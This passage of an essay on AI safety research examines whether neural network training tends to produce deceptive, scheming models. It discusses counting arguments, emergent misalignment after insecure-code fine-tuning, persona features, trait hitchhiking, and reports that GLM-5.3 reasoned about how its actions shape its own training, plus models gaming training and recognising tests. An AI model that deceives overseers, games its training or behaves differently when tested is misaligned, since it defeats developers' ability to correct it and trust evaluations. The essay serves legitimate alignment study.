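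**With low path dependence**, he compares the final models and starts by counting. There is only one way to be Jesus, there are several ways to be Luther, and there are a great many ways to be Pascal, because Pascal can want anything at all in the long run. He then restates the count in terms of simplicity. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how much it takes to specify their goals. If the intended goal took 50 bits to specify and the simplest long-term goal took 10, a method that halved a model's chances for every extra bit would favour the deceptive model by $2^{40}$ to 1, about a trillion to one. (The bit counts are invented.)

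Training that favours speed would work against deceptive models, because they have to reason from their own goal to the one in training. Hubinger doubts that this will be enough to prevent deception. The smallest network that fits its training data tends to do worst on new data, and he takes this as a sign that useful training favours simplicity over speed. He describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning how large a bias towards deception they have to overcome. If the number is 10, a modest change to training might be enough, but if it is 10,000, they would have to redesign training. He doesn't know which is closer.

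The selection account resembles low path dependence, in which training can in effect reach every solution that fits, and a general preference determines which one it ends with, as in Wentworth's example of Solomonoff induction. Kokotajlo's version has no such preference. If training picked at random from an enormous set, two runs would almost never end with the same ticket, whereas Hubinger expects runs to agree under low path dependence. The races between neurons are closer to high path dependence, since small differences at the start can decide which neuron wins.

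### The case against counting

Belrose and Pope (2024) made the best-known attack on this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all functions that get the 992 right are useless on the other problems, and one picked at random would answer a new problem correctly about once in 19,999 tries, but networks do learn to add.

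Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did about as badly as guessing on test data. Many had weights close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on the test. SGD avoided a great many bad networks that fit the data, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks training will probably produce a harmful solution just because one exists and fits.

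Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They also object to treating a goal as a separate part that one could swap without changing the rest of the model, and argue that networks are more likely to learn habits that people later describe as goals. They put the chance that future systems will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

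Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things. One should count programs, or settings of the weights, and many of these can compute the same function. Suppose all programs are 3,000 bits long, and the data are points on a straight line. If a program that draws the line needs 50 bits, the other 2,950 can be anything, so there are $2^{2950}$ such programs. If memorizing the points takes 2,000 bits, only $2^{1000}$ programs do it, even counting every possible answer elsewhere. Counted this way, the line wins easily, and the parody fails. (The argument is Hubinger's, the figures invented.)

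This seems right, but it also undermines the talk's count of one Jesus and many Pascals because, as a critic pointed out, a vast number of weight settings would give an internally aligned model too. Hubinger replied that the talk was only a high-level explanation. He said he would be happy to count weight settings, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do it effectively.

In a later comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are the same argument. He reasoned that specifying that a model has some goal takes fewer bits than specifying that its goal is to be helpful, and the bits left over can be filled with anything. He conceded that deception also requires planning ability, which counts against it, and that random networks definitely lack this ability. He replied that people worried about powerful AI assume training has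 already supplied it. That assumption may be fair for the end of training, but it doesn't support the claim about the first update, when the bits needed to build a planner could easily exceed the bits saved on its goal.

### Carlsmith's assessment

In the section of his report titled *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the final properties of the model*, Carlsmith separates two versions of the counting argument. The strict version goes directly from "there are more schemers that perform well" to "SGD probably selects a schemer". He doesn't rely on it, because SGD may be biased toward one kind of model. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, you can't conclude that someone who ate out there had Chinese food, because they may like Mexican food better.

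He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still perform well, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal but says it is the one that moves him. He put the overall chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level and was trained with standard methods.

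Belrose and Pope think their parody defeats the hazy version too. Carlsmith replied that before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously. Learning that SGD avoids overfitting is evidence about its biases, but you then have to show that the same biases work against scheming. If SGD generalizes well because it is biased towards simplicity, and schemers can have simpler goals, that bias might even favour scheming.

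He also shows how quickly a preference for non-schemers could outweigh their small number. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal that performs well, and that each step of gradient descent can cut the options in half. Then 100 steps would be enough to find a non-schemer, and large training runs have far more steps. This works only if those steps favour the non-schemer. In Kokotajlo's version, the tickets tie exactly on the training data, so the steps that fit the data don't change the ratio. Any small disadvantage of deception, such as the $c$ in the formula above, would break the tie, so the size of that disadvantage matters more than the number of tickets.

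The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) takes a position between the two camps. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no meaning here until someone specifies the sampling process. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of sampling. The author answered that most DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse would produce something without legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author still thinks counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train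 models.

### Whether repeated runs agree

Researchers can at least test how much the outcome varies between runs by changing the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, including its initial weights.

The most relevant results for language models come from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared five runs at each of several sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and measured how much the runs' predictions for the next token differed. The pattern had four phases:

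1. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they barely differed.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each token is.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context.
4. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, at about the time induction heads formed. The smallest ended roughly as far apart as they had begun.

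Loss fell throughout, so the models were all improving in the third phase, but in different ways. Larger models converged again faster, which suggests that path dependence may weaken with size, though even the largest had only 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The runs ended up close together on common words but disagreed more on rare tokens after training than before it.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a language model's attention heads respond to different kinds of token, and reports very similar large-scale structure in four runs. *Neural Expansion* (2026) tracks a geometric measure of how networks treat pairs of MNIST images from the same class. The measure ranged from 13% to 99.96% in untrained fully connected networks, but was between 88.8% and 89.0% after training from each of five seeds. Training removed nearly all of the initial difference,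 as someone who doubts the influence of initial weights would expect, though this is one measure on an easy task.

By contrast, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer. Across ten seeds, this figure had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst runs were 83 percentage points apart. The paper compares this with an earlier study of 50 ResNet-50 networks, whose accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1%. Networks can therefore differ little in accuracy on ordinary test images, while a change of seed alone can greatly change some other property.

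The unusual inputs on which runs disagree matter most for deception. Disagreement on rare tokens is hardly a sign of scheming, but it means that close agreement on average is weak evidence about behavior in rare situations. Even complete agreement would not be reassuring, because if Hubinger is right about low path dependence, ten runs that reached the same solution could all be deceptive.

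## Fine-tuning, where training starts from circuits already learned

In 2021, alongside his argument about random networks, Demski made a claim about GPT-3, a network already trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers usually follow this stage, called pretraining, with fine-tuning, which continues training on much less data to get the behaviour they want. Demski thought light fine-tuning could probably get better answers out of GPT-3, and that if the answers became much better, GPT-3 already had the ability before fine-tuning.

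As a test, Demski suggested training a second model to predict upvotes on question-and-answer websites, then fine-tuning GPT-3 to write answers that this model scores highly. If fine-tuning barely improved the answers, GPT-3 probably had little ability that it wasn't already showing. If the new answers were better than the ones on the websites, that would suggest GPT-3 already contained the knowledge behind them, because the upvotes could hardly have supplied it. Demski would also count this as significant evidence that GPT-3 had a kind of inner optimizer, so he thought a very good result should make people more cautious.

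The argument that a model contains an inner optimizer is much weaker than the argument about its abilities. Demski himself pointed out that an image classifier contains more information about images than its labels reveal, and that this doesn't imply inner optimization. One reader compared GPT-3 to a chameleon because its training rewarded matching the surrounding text, even its bad spelling, which requires no intention to hide anything.

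The inference about ability is good because fine-tuning can supply so little information. If each answer is graded only pass or fail, 10,000 graded answers provide at most 10,000 bits of reward. Recording the weights of the small MNIST network that Pensia and colleagues rebuilt takes about 2.6 million bits. The questions also carry some information, but if so little feedback makes a model competent at chemistry, most of that competence must have come from pretraining.

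The selection account is far more plausible for fine-tuning than for training a random network. A pretrained model already has circuits, such as induction heads, that respond to ordinary text with all the other weights in place, although pretraining had to construct them first. Wentworth's objection to hidden dog recognizers, that nothing in the running network responds to dogs, doesn't apply to these circuits.

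### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

Much fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly scored answers more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after this stage in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. The altered weights were scattered through nearly every part of each model.

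Two further experiments seem to support the idea that a particular subnetwork was already present in the pretrained model. In the first, Mukherjee and colleagues went back to the starting weights and trained only the ones that had changed. The resulting model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% when all the weights could change, and 90.5% of its weights matched those of the fully trained model. Most of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights are the same in both models. If that run froze 77 to 80% of the weights, as their other figures for the same method suggest, only 50 to 60% of the trained weights matched.

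The second experiment compared two runs that differed only in their random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, so if the choice of weights were random, 36.7% of those changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was about 60%. It was still well above chance when the data and the algorithm differed as well as the seed.

Some of this overlap may come from rounding. These models store weights with only two or three significant digits, so a weight near 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes, while a smaller weight can move less and still change. Two runs could therefore show changes in the same weights partly because those weights are small.

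Mukherjee and colleagues found that the choice between reinforcement learning and ordinary supervised training was not the main cause of the small updates.

| Type of fine-tuning | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on text from elsewhere | 6–15% |
| Supervised, on the model's own best answers | 91.2% |
| Preference training, on unfamiliar answers | 7.7% |
| Preference training, on familiar answers | 81.4% |

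Preference training here means DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Few weights change when the training text resembles what the model already writes. This fits Demski's claim about ability, since a model that can already produce good answers needs only a small adjustment, not a special subnetwork, to produce them more often.

Adewuyi (2025), in *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, tried to identify the important weights before reinforcement learning began. He estimated how much each weight influenced the model's output, trained only the most influential 1%, and got results comparable to training all the weights. A random 1%, which he had expected to do worse, did about as well.

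Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, then repeated this with 20 random masks, each selecting which weights to train, on each of several tasks, including school mathematics and sorting names. Training with nearly any of these masks matched or beat training every weight. For any two masks, about 0.5% of the weights in either were in both, as expected by chance. Performance collapsed only when they trained fewer than about one weight in 10,000. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, which is small for a language model.

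Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that pretrained models contain many winning tickets, but they use "ticket" differently from Frankle and Carbin, who removed the weights outside the mask. Here the mask only determines which weights may change, and the other 99% stay in place and do most of the computing. A language model with all but a random 1% of its weights set to zero would presumably produce nonsense.

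Their own explanation also counts against special subnetworks. They estimate that in one model, only about 44 directions of change in the weights had much effect on behaviour. Almost any large enough set of weights can produce a change in those directions. The choice of weights still makes some difference. In the 2025 experiments, the random weights needed a learning rate 50 to 100 times the usual one, while the most influential 1% needed only five times the usual rate. But if reinforcement learning selects anything, it selects among behaviours the whole network can already produce.

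### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, is a more worrying case for selection. In the original 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

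The code examples contain nothing about dictators, so the content of those answers must come from earlier training. This resembles Demski's two training runs, since the developers' data produced malign behaviour that none of the examples showed. But here the data favoured the malign outcome over a benign one, because it suggested a bad author and the model generalized from that. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

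*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to features inside GPT-4o, using a method that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. One feature corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers without any fine-tuning on bad examples.

In several other models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted only 7 to 27% of the features. In every model, it strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed the strength of existing features. But such counts can overstate how much fine-tuning relies on existing features, because a list of features made from the original model would leave out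 any that fine-tuning created.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most thorough test, on a model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same replies twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, any difference in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions of activity that captured most of this difference. The directions for different subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

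He then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, or added them to a model that had not been fine-tuned on it.

| | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

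Adding a random direction of the same size caused no misalignment. This is much better evidence for selection than any of the masks, because Nadaf identified the structure before the training that used it, and changing that structure changed the outcome.

In the first row's experiment, however, removing the directions also stopped the model from giving bad advice on the subject it had trained on, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent a reckless character. He also tried removing the directions after fine-tuning, which eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either the model could produce the misbehaviour in other ways by then, or the later removal was less effective.

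A model can have a direction that represents reckless speakers without having a reckless goal, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. Nadaf found no misaligned answers in a sample of 400 from the model before fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is also usually open. A model that praises dictators when asked an innocent question isn't behaving well to protect a hidden goal. The features also may not come entirely from pretraining, because both GPT-4o and Nadaf's model had been fine-tuned to be helpful assistants before these experiments began.

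Nadaf also measured how the first step of fine-tuning would shift the model's preference for misaligned answers to each question. These first-step shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts as late as step 375, roughly as one would expect if fine-tuning stayed near the pretrained network's tangent space. Much of the correlation arises because some answers shift easily under any training, even on harmless material.

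Conjecture's question about removing dangerous circuits before training makes more sense for fine-tuning, since a pretrained model at least has features to look for. Removing them permanently may still be difficult. After Nadaf edited a fine-tuned model's weights to remove the persona directions, he could induce misalignment again with an intervention of the same strength as before. About 97% of the structure he then found lay in the directions he had tried to remove.

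### What pretraining text contributes

If a model's stock of characters comes from its pretraining text, developers can change the stock by changing the text. Researchers tried this in early 2026, using an approach called alignment pretraining. They varied how much of the text showed AI systems behaving badly and added artificial documents, both technical writing and fiction, in which AI systems behave well. Both changes affected how readily the finished model behaved like an aligned AI rather than a misaligned one. One supporter of the approach says that such documents have a deeper effect when spread throughout pretraining than when added near the end, and that brief fine-tuning has the shallowest effect.

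The results suggest that the candidates available to alignment training depend on data that developers control. A critic in an online discussion of the work doubted that controlling the data would affect the most dangerous candidate. Suppose that training works like Bayesian inference, and that a network starts with two hypotheses, an aligned AI and an AI that pretends to be aligned until it reads a convincing argument that developers would use to replace it. As in Wentworth's example of Solomonoff induction, text that both hypotheses predict equally well can't change their relative odds.

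The supporter replied that the text need not be neutral between the two. Stories could follow AI systems for centuries after release and show them passing up many good opportunities to seize power. An AI that kept waiting would risk being discovered or having another AI act first, so long restraint is some evidence of sincerity. The critic worried about an AI that never reveals itself in any situation developers would test or write about, and no such story rules that out. But the critic conceded that the conclusion doesn't follow if training isn't Bayesian.

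A third participant thought that even if a random network with a trillion weights contained both an aligned superintelligence and a deceptive one, people should care about the systems that training produces. The critic had assumed that a random network contains both. None of the experiments on fine-tuning shows that a random network contains a deceptive circuit. Researchers found the persona features only in models already pretrained on vast amounts of text, much of which describes people who lie.

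### The base case for a pretrained model

Developers who want to keep a model in a safe basin during alignment training need a different base case from the one Demski questioned. They have to show that the pretrained model has no deceptive tendencies when that training begins, or at least that any it has are too weak to survive it.

The claim that a pretrained model isn't deceptive is harder to believe than the same claim about a random network. A pretrained model can already write dialogue for liars and explain how AI training works. With those skills, even a weak tendency to deceive might be rewarded and survive training. But developers can test a pretrained model by questioning it and examining its features, whereas a random network outputs only noise.

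Tests on a sample of answers can easily miss a rare tendency. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 400 tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how reinforcement learning can make a rare trait common even when nobody rewards it. They use an equation that biologists developed to describe natural selection. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $\omega$ be how many times as likely an update makes that answer. The proportion of answers that show the trait then changes by

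$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

If 10% of answers show the trait and an update makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average, the proportion rises to 15%. Even a trait that starts in one answer in 1,000 will appear in 93% of answers after 100 updates if each update multiplies its odds by 1.1.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the hint. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is more reliable than guessing. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test.

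In a toy version with 16 fixed answers to each of 512 prompts, a trait that no answer shows cannot spread. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a trait is rarely absent altogether, and the base case is harder to secure than the toy version suggests. The equation also doesn't settle whether training selects or constructs in Wentworth's sense, because it holds however $\omega$ comes about, even if an update makes an answer more likely by building a new circuit. To find out why a trait spreads, researchers have to separate the pressures behind $\omega$, which is the aim of the framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

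In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research examined transcripts from standard tests. They noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it considered that a misaligned action could earn reinforcement and so become more common. The tests didn't mention training, and nobody had asked the model to consider it.

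Hubinger and colleagues say that deceptive behaviour requires, among other things, a model of the training process, and GLM-5.3's reasoning suggests that a current AI system can have one. In the examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it took to be its developers'. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, but they don't report that it did.

Their best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, as the model made elaborate efforts to work out what would earn reward. If so, a model could satisfy the base case at the end of pretraining but fail it when alignment training begins, because developers may first use reinforcement learning to improve its abilities. A researcher who examined reward-seeking in another model, whose abilities were probably typical of late 2024, had a similar worry. The researcher concluded that,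 by the time alignment training starts, such models are more able than expected to discover ways of gaming training.

Checking the base case by testing behaviour may also become harder. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment evaluation results. Højmark and Newman want evaluators to look for reasoning about being tested throughout training, not just in the finished model. Comparing versions of GLM-5.3 saved before and after each training stage could show whether it already reasoned this way when alignment training began.
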